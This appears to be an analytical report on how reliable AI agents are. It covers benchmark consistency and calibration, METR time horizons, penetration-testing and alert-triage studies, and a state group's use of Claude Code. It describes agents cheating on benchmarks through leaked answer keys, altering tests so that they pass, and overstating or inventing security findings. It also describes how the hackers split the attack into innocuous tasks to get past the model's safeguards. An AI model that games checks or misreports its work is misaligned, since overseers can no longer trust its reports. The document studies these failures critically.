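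Claude 3 Haiku also scores 0.84 on GAIA, but only because it nearly always fails. This table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), run without extended reasoning. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 60.3% |
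| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 99% | 100% | 36% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 is much more accurate on both benchmarks, but it is hardly more consistent on τ-bench and much less consistent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they can approach a problem in more ways.

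Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. An agent that is right 13 percent of the time cannot score below about 0.55 for outcome consistency, however erratic it is, because it fails most runs. For an agent that is right 33 percent of the time, the minimum is about 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent. Luck also affects the scores when there are only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, not zero, because some sets of five runs agree by chance.

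Comparing agents of similar accuracy is therefore fairer, and they can still differ greatly in consistency. One agent on the GAIA page is right 63 percent of the time and scores 0.60 for outcome consistency, so at least 42 percent of its questions had mixed results. Another is right 69 percent of the time and scores 0.84, so no more than 25 percent of its questions did. The second agent would be far easier to delegate work to, because its owner could learn which tasks it can do.

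The researchers also measured how similarly an agent worked from one run to the next. One score compares how often the agent uses each kind of action, such as a web search. Another compares the order of the actions by counting how many changes would turn one run's sequence into the other's. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, both use only successful runs. On GAIA, agents scored between 0.71 and 0.90 for their choice of actions but only between 0.53 and 0.79 for the order. The varying order makes an agent's work harder for a security team to audit, since there is no standard sequence to compare a suspicious run with. It doesn't necessarily make the work worse, since two competent analysts might also check the same logs in a different order.

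On GAIA, the time, money and number of calls an agent needed for the same question also varied between runs, typically by 26 to 62 percent of the average. These percentages come from resource-use scores of 0.54 to 0.77. The score is e^(−v), where v is the typical variation between runs as a fraction of the average.

### Knowing when it is wrong

To measure calibration, the researchers group an agent's results by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

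The predictability score is the Brier score, which combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, so an agent that is 90 percent confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues found clear progress in calibration, especially in Claude models. But an agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting any better at judging whether it is right. For example, if an agent always reports 90 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 20 to 60 percent, its calibration score rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

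Something close to this seems to have happened on τ-bench, where the researchers found all the agents severely overconfident. Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 20.5 percent and an average gap of 67 points between confidence and accuracy, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 88 percent if it was overconfident throughout. The same calculation also gives about 88 percent for GPT-5.2, a later model, which looks better calibrated because it was right more often.

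The improvement looks more genuine on GAIA, where, by the same reasoning, average confidence fell from about 75 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to about 52 percent for GPT-5.2 even though accuracy rose. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the study that was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination matters more for deciding which results to check, and it has improved much less. On τ-bench it has generally risen in recent models, but from such a low level that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence scores that picked out failures even modestly better than random selection. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and it has fallen in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA is right 79 percent of the time but scores 0.57 on discrimination, below Claude 3 Haiku's 0.73.

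An analyst using an agent like the more accurate one would get about one wrong answer in five, and the agent's confidence would barely help her find it. She would have to check every answer or accept the errors. The older agent's confidence is more informative, but the agent gets so few answers right that this is of little use.

These results apply only to agents' self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because users of commercial models usually cannot see the models' internal probabilities. Another model could review the agent's work instead, or an organisation could train a separate program to predict failures from past runs. Either might be better at telling successful runs from failed ones, but would cost more.

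Errors in a benchmark also distort these scores. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 flawed tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved markedly, but consistency did not reliably improve.

### Rewording, faults and broken rules

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Agents handled technical faults and new data formats well but reworded questions less well, which surprised the researchers. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for faults, while scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 for rewording, so its accuracy fell from 68.5 percent to about 53 percent when users phrased the questions casually.

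The fault test was probably too easy. Each tool call had a 20 percent chance of a simulated fault. But in the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries fail only 10.5 percent of the time, so an error reaches the agent on about 2 percent of its calls.

Ninety percent of the simulated faults were obvious ones, such as timeouts and server errors, and only 5 percent returned incomplete data. Incomplete data can do more harm in security work, because an agent that searches a log and receives half the entries without an error message may conclude that no intrusion took place.

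The rewording test may understate how sensitive agents are to phrasing if rewording sometimes made questions easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one reworded version, the user mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Wording mattered less on τ-bench, where an agent can take only a limited number of actions, than on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead it to run a completely different web search.

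Agents improved most at following rules. The τ-bench rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong payments, identity checks and customers' attempts to talk the agent out of a policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5 percent. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

However, the violations did not become much less serious. Each violation is given a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The safety score multiplies the average severity by the share of tasks with a violation and subtracts the result from 1. On τ-bench, average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure is uncertain because the model broke so few rules, but the comparison suggests that better compliance makes harm rarer without making the remaining harm much milder. If so, limiting what an agent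 can reach is as necessary as before.

### What the study leaves open

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, and another might give quite different results. They plan to try two popular coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The τ-bench results are coarse because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy.

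The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which could misjudge a violation, and the study leaves human validation of those scores to future work. Setting the temperature to zero probably overstates the agents' consistency, because some need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy and would then vary more. The study ends in May 2026, so it does not cover the stronger models released since.

The researchers answer two objections in the appendix. One is that enough capability would make separate reliability scores redundant. They reply that current agents are nowhere near perfect accuracy, and that until agents reach it, those with similar accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the pair on GAIA did. They add that agents will remain far from perfect for the foreseeable future because people keep building harder benchmarks.

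That last point is less convincing for an organisation that needs an agent for only one job. If an agent sorts phishing reports almost perfectly, its failure on a newer, harder benchmark does not matter to the security team. For that job, high accuracy could make the other scores redundant. The team would still need to run its own cases many times to find out whether the agent was that accurate, and repeat the tests as attackers changed their methods.

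The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. The researchers accept this and suggest that users weight the scores to suit their purpose. In security work, two identical alerts should get the same verdict, but an agent looking for software flaws may find more of them if it tries something different on each run.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's time horizons are another way to compare capability with reliability. If models' 80 percent horizons grow as fast as their 50 percent horizons, the length of task they can do reliably is keeping pace with the length they can do at all.

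On METR's original set of tasks, reliability did not keep pace with capability in late 2025. The last column gives the 80 percent horizon that the constant-failure-rate model predicts.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
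| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, METR's 50 percent time horizon more than doubled, but the 80 percent horizon rose by only two minutes. If the failure rate were constant over the course of a task, a model with Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon would succeed four times in five on tasks of an hour and a half. A logistic curve through METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of about two in three on those tasks.

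The mismatch means the model's success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. As in METR's earlier data, the cause could be either a failure rate that drops during a task or a mix of easy and hard tasks.

The mismatch could also be partly noise. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That uncertainty alone is probably not enough to explain the gap, because with a constant failure rate, an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50 percent horizon of about 84 minutes, which is below the interval. But the 80 percent figure is uncertain too, and a few unlucky failures on very short tasks can lower it a lot.

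METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks but kept the same method, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *METR Time Horizons* describes the new set as having more long tasks and leaving out some flawed ones. On this set, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

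That 80 percent horizon is nearly seven times as long as Opus 4.5's. The change of tasks may explain some of the difference, but it is too large to dismiss, and it is the best evidence that dependable performance can also improve quickly. The 80 percent horizon is still well short of the 5 hours 9 minutes that a constant failure rate would give for a 16-hour horizon. The true shortfall may be greater, since 16 hours is a minimum. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

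METR's 80 percent horizon can grow quickly while consistency in the Princeton study grows slowly, because they measure different things. A model has an 80 percent success rate on tasks of a given length if it always succeeds on four fifths of them and always fails on the rest, or if it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on each one. Outcome consistency would be perfect in the first case and 0.36 in the second, apart from chance variation. A longer 80 percent horizon means that a security team can give an agent longer tasks, but the team cannot infer from it whether an agent that completes a task today will complete it again tomorrow.

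### How cheating affects the measurements

Both kinds of measurement count a task as done when the agent gives the right answer, but some agents get the answer without doing the task. The Princeton group checked its GAIA software and found three ways for an agent to cheat. The folder with each question's input also held a file containing the answer. The names of attached files revealed that the question came from GAIA. Some websites had copies of the answers, and many agents went straight to them.

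The researchers removed the answers from the file, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the main websites. They also fixed faults that had made some tasks impossible, such as a missing component that caused agents to fail every question with an Excel spreadsheet. GAIA scores in the final version therefore differ from those in the draft for reasons unrelated to the models. An agent could still find a copy of the answers on a website the researchers do not know about.

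Cheating can make an agent look reliable as well as capable. If it finds the answer key every time, it gets the same right answer on all five runs, and its high confidence is justified. Its accuracy, consistency and calibration scores all rise, but the real problems an organisation gives it will have no answer key.

METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three time horizons for the model, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust.

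The way an evaluator scores cheating can change the results considerably. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. A time horizon magnifies such differences. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50 to 60 percent doubles the 50 percent horizon.

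Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone measuring capability may not want to, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding those runs could inflate the model's score, however, since it may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. A security team that wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure. If an agent is asked to fix a vulnerability and alters the test so that it passes, the vulnerability is still there and the team has a false report that it is fixed.

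## Controlled tests of agents doing security work

Agents that search a network for weaknesses sometimes report ones that don't exist. Agents that triage alerts are more likely to make the opposite mistake and close an alert about a real attack. Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 recorded both kinds of error, though in some of them false reports didn't affect the score or each agent ran only once.

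### Professionals and agents on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the computer science network of a large research university. The network was in use and had about 8,000 machines, and the researchers had not added or removed any. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and about ten hours.

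The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and can run several of them at once. They tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five models for the supervisor.

The mixed-model version submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid (82 percent), and outscored nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid, and it outscored five of the professionals.

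The six existing agents did worse. Two refused the task and a third stalled early, so those three found nothing. The other three were OpenAI's Codex and a research scaffold called CyAgent, run with two different models. Together they submitted 19 findings, of which 12 were valid.

The professionals were much more precise. According to the published figures, 69 of their 71 submissions were valid, one was a duplicate, and one was a false report. The two versions of ARTEMIS made six false reports and one duplicate in 22 submissions.

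### What the false findings were

In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password on a login page, received the status code for a successful web request, and reported that it had logged in. The server had rejected the password and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. A person using a browser would have seen the login page and known at once that the login had failed.

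Both false findings from the mixed-model version also claimed access that the graders did not accept, one to a database and the other to several systems through reused passwords. The agent rated the first as high severity and the second as critical, so a security team would probably have checked them first. Three of the GPT-5 version's four false findings concerned parts of a web application that anyone could reach. These look more like overstatements, because the pages apparently existed but the graders did not consider them vulnerabilities.

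The mixed-model version also rated three of its nine true findings as more severe than the graders did, and one as less severe. The professionals more often underrated severity.

ARTEMIS has a separate triage module meant to stop false findings. It checks that a report describes a plausible flaw, is within scope and does not repeat an earlier report, then tries to reproduce the flaw. If any check fails, the module sends the report back to the supervisor. Otherwise, it assigns a severity and submits the finding. Lin and colleagues write that the module greatly reduces false positives, but they report no run without it, so how many it stopped is unknown.

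Reproducing a finding is also a weak check on an error like the false login, because a second attempt will return the same code, and a module that reads the code the same way will confirm the mistake. To catch the error, the module would have to look for something only a logged-in user could see.

The scoring did not penalise false findings. A valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how difficult it was to detect and exploit. If each false finding had instead been deducted at the value of its claimed severity, the mixed-model version would have lost 13 points and fallen from second place to fourth. That would still be a strong result, but the difference would matter to a client who pays people to check reports.

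The low price quoted for ARTEMIS, about $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version, which was less precise than the mixed-model version. The mixed-model version cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of checking the findings.

### What the agents missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through an unprotected web page. ARTEMIS has trouble operating graphical pages, so it reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could, because its encryption was out of date and their browsers would not load its page.

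The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 trials. It found one flaw with the most detailed hint and the third most detailed, but not the second, so luck probably played a part. When the hints were vague, it often reported lesser flaws on the same machine and missed the important one. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS is better at exploiting a flaw than at noticing it.

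Some conditions made the work easier than a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally block. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it, and no agent left the permitted scope. (In a later British test, a Mythos 5 agent targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.) The professionals had less time than usual, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

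The ranking also needs some caution because the same people built ARTEMIS and designed the scoring. According to an appendix, they created a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the strongest professionals worked on this network. If the second-placed agent was that version, it had an advantage it would not have on other networks. Each version ran only once, so the study cannot show whether ARTEMIS would find the same nine flaws again.

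### A 32-step attack, run ten times

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the same attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

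AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. An intruder who got that far would be a serious problem for a company, even though the attempt counts as a failure in the test.

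If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of a complete takeover, an attacker has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 97 percent chance in ten (1 − 0.7^10). The 30 percent estimate comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Even at 7 percent, ten attempts would produce at least one takeover about half the time.

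Treating the runs as independent is more reasonable here than for an average over many different tasks, because every run attacked the same network. However, the 97 percent applies only to that network. An agent that succeeds three times in ten on The Last Ones might fail every time on another network, where retrying would not help.

The same unreliability is a problem for defenders who use an agent to test their own systems. If a company with a network like this ran the agent once, it would have a 70 percent chance of missing the full attack and might wrongly conclude that its network was safe. It would need nine runs for a better than 95 percent chance of seeing the full attack at least once.

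Agents soon did better on AISI's tests. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good agents would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

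Agents are far more dependable on separate tasks than on a whole attack. AISI has six separate security tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a tight limit on how much text it could process, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit. Yet it completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, less than a third of the time. Compounding may explain some of this, since an agent with a 96.3 percent chance of completing each step has only a 30 percent chance of completing all 32.

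In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered models that anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI put the price of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, about $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well than GLM-5.2. Lower prices make retries cheaper, but retrying doesn't help an attacker if the agent always stalls at the same step.

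These simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. An attacker can count on ten tries only if nobody reacts to the failed ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a related argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because developers' safeguards could also explain it.

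### When monitoring is present

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which AISI staff used several models to look for flaws in a test copy of their research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform.

One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which also had a sensor on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. If a company had only the basic system, an unreliable attacker could have kept retrying without limit.

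The exercise also showed how much work overstated findings can create. AISI's staff had an agent read the source code, let an agent explore the platform by itself, and had a security researcher direct an agent and approve each action. Of the three methods, reading the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". But an experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Overall, this method took more human time than either of the others.

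The other two methods gave more conclusive results. Both uncovered a previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps, and one model found it for less than £150. The agent had to carry out the attack to reach the data, so its success was strong evidence that the flaw was real. AISI does not publish how many reports were true or false, so readers cannot calculate each method's precision.

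### Deciding whether an alert matters

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of alert triage. The test runs real monitoring software on four days of recorded logs from a network under attack. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for in the logs, then escalates the alert to an analyst or dismisses it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

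The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, using the same tools and model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They then designed a sixth, AIDA, to correct the faults they found. Some counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Approach | How it decides | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40%) | 1 |
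| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separate agents propose, challenge and judge a decision | 7 (3%) | 12 |

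Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attack alerts of the original five and raised the fewest false alarms. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worse on both counts. Self-Consistency escalated an alert only when two of its three runs agreed, so it raised fewer false alarms than a single ReAct run but missed slightly more attack alerts.

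All 225 alerts came from a single campaign, so missing 40 percent of them does not mean missing 40 percent of attacks. Automated scans of websites triggered 220 of them. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 alerts, so an analyst would have had plenty of chances to notice that something was wrong. A high miss rate is more dangerous when an attack sets off only one or two alerts.

All five approaches caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts and all five missed 26, while the other 167 were caught by some and missed by others. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five flagged it would have caught 199 of the attack alerts, but would also have raised 143 false alarms. So the model could recognise most of the attack alerts, but whether it did depended on how the scaffold organised its work.

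### How the investigations failed

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts it investigated when it found no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0 and 27.6 percent in the same two situations. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that had found no records.

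An empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. The agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 82 percent of these were harmless, the same share as in the whole test. Closing alerts at random would have been equally accurate.

Searching for longer did not help if the extra searches also found nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 percent after two empty results. Some alerts may be harder to investigate, so the empty results may not have caused all of the wrong decisions. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt performed about equally well on the attack alerts where both found records, which suggests that ReAct did worse overall mainly because it more often found none.

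Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Most of the changes turned a dismissal into an escalation, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent changed its decision without finding any new record.

Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. Missed attack alerts rose from 104 to 158, and false alarms rose from about 16 to 69. A SOC that added a self-review step could therefore pay more for a less accurate agent.

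Closing an alert should require better evidence than escalating it, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but perhaps nobody will look at a closed one. But in four of the five approaches, the agent had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

### Separating the investigator from the judge

In AIDA, one agent investigates, commits to a decision and cites its evidence. A second agent sees the decision and the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A third, the judge, either decides or asks for more evidence. An ordinary program carries out the searches and records every result in a log that nobody can overwrite. To dismiss an alert, the judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. To escalate, it needs concrete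 evidence of an attack.

In one case, the investigator found seven logins to an email account from the same address within three minutes and classified them as an attack with 95 percent confidence. The second agent pointed out that the address was internal, that no login had failed, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert.

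AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4 percent for Direct-Prompt. It sent more alerts to analysts than any other approach, 18.4 percent of the total, but 218 of those 230 alerts were real. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

The challenge and the judge reduced AIDA's false alarms but not the number of attack alerts it missed. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. In a test on 300 alerts, the investigator alone missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as the complete system. The complete system cut false alarms from 5 to 1, but processed more than five times as much text.

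The investigator's instructions probably matter more. They tell it that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that an empty search doesn't prove an alert is harmless, and that for scans, the alert is often the only sign of an attack. If so, a team could get most of the protection against missed attacks by giving a single agent better instructions, and add the judge only if false alarms were taking up too much time.

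Those instructions also suit this test very well. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in this sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules, without investigating, would have missed only 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. The researchers also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same attack.

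AIDA did much worse on the five remaining attack alerts. It missed all three from scans of network services and one of the two from an intruder gaining higher privileges. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few for a conclusion. But an intruder gaining privileges is more urgent than a website scan, and the overall miss rate of 3.1 percent gives almost no indication of how well AIDA detects such intruders.

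AIDA's results on a second recorded attack are more encouraging. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with 2 false alarms. This attack included more kinds of activity, and the researchers did not change the instructions. However, they report no results for the other five approaches on this attack, so AIDA can't be compared with them there.

AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. On the sample of 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B missed no attack alerts but raised about 31 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B missed 91 percent of the attack alerts, and when it investigated for another round, it spoiled more decisions than it corrected. A SOC that changed only the model in a system like this could therefore go from too many false alarms to too many missed attacks.

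Attacks would probably account for a much smaller share of alerts in a real SOC than the 18 percent in the test. If 10 alerts in 10,000 were real, as in the earlier example, AIDA's precision would be about 8 percent instead of 95 at the same error rates. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as a support tool for analysts, and they recommend that humans review high-impact decisions.

The test ran each approach only once per alert, so it does not show whether an agent would make the same decision if given the same alert again. If the agent's misses are random, an analyst will probably see an attack that sets off many alerts eventually. If the agent always misses the same kind of alert, an attacker who discovers this can rely on it.

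### Tests that measure other kinds of error

The 2025 tests of CORTEX, by Wei and colleagues, used investigations from working SOCs, which makes the data more realistic than data from a replayed attack. CORTEX divides the work among several agents and escalates an alert if any of its specialised checks finds a problem. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took about two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent.

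F1 combines precision with the share of real cases caught, so a system's score doesn't show whether it tends to miss real cases or raise false alarms. A system that never raises a false alarm but misses 36 percent of real cases has an F1 of 0.78, and so does one that catches every real case but is wrong in 36 percent of its escalations. The first could let an intruder through, while the second would mainly waste analysts' time. Wei and colleagues list the share of real cases caught among their measures but give no figure for it.

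The CORTEX paper reports that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9 to 14.2 percent, but it defines the term unusually, so the figure may measure missed cases. Under the definition as written, about one in seven of the alerts that CORTEX closed needed action. If the researchers meant the usual definition, the figure measures false alarms and the number of missed cases is unknown. A buyer would need to ask which is correct, especially as four of the seven researchers work for a security company.

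Simbian, another company in the AI-led security operations market, built a benchmark that uses real logs and tracks the cost of detection. SecurityBrief reports that current frontier models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian has a commercial interest in how buyers see those models, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, tested a later stage of the work, tracing an attack that an analyst already knows about. They staged eight attacks on a fictional company and wrote questions about them that an agent answers by searching 57 tables of logs. For example, the agent might start with one alert and have to find which account or address appears in another alert further along the trail.

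A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn 0.4 if it contains the last clue before the solution, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's average. Because of the partial credit, this score isn't the share of questions it answered correctly. Its average ranged from 0.825 on a case of email fraud to 0.491 on an intrusion that began with phishing.

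The benchmark cannot measure false alarms, because every question assumes that an attack took place. It also does not measure missed attacks in the sense of ALERT-BENCH, because the agent starts from an alert that someone has already recognised as important. A low score means that the agent would lose track of the intruder and leave the team unsure which accounts and machines the intruder had reached.

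## Threat reports on attackers who use AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude's false results were still an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. A year later, Google reported an AI system that found and exploited software flaws without human involvement in either step, and the Swiss government confirmed four successful attacks by AI agents. Attackers can succeed with unreliable agents, although one criminal's agents worked for four days in 2026 and earned him nothing.

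### How the hackers and Claude divided the work

Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scaffold split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

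According to Anthropic, a person chose the targets and had to approve three later steps: attacking a system Claude had explored, using stolen credentials to reach other systems, and taking data out.

| Task | Claude's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

In these examples, people supplied between 1 and 14 percent of the combined time. For the whole campaign, Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of the effort and Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent. It based these estimates on activity patterns and on the number and speed of requests, which at times reached several per second. Nobody could type commands that fast, so Claude must have been working largely by itself. The exact percentages are harder to interpret because Anthropic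 doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work, and five minutes spent deciding which database to steal may take more skill than four hours of automated scanning.

### What Claude's errors cost the hackers

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. The hackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic concluded that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

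Anthropic does not say how many credentials failed or how much time the hackers lost, so it is unclear how much the agent's errors hindered them. Two to ten minutes also seems too short for a person to carefully check hours of an agent's work, so software probably did much of the checking. Claude tried stolen credentials on the victims' systems, and it confirmed that an exploit worked by checking whether the attacked machine sent back a signal. Tests like these catch made-up passwords but not overstated findings, which went uncorrected unless a person noticed them.

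The approval points are not proof that Claude's errors kept people involved, because a state espionage group has other reasons to keep control of an attack. A careless intrusion could cause a diplomatic dispute or reveal access that the group wanted to keep, so the group might have required human approval even if the agent had never invented anything.

The evidence therefore better supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Claude's errors made the campaign less efficient, but we can only guess whether the hackers would have removed the human approvals if Claude had been more accurate.

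### Doubts about Anthropic's account

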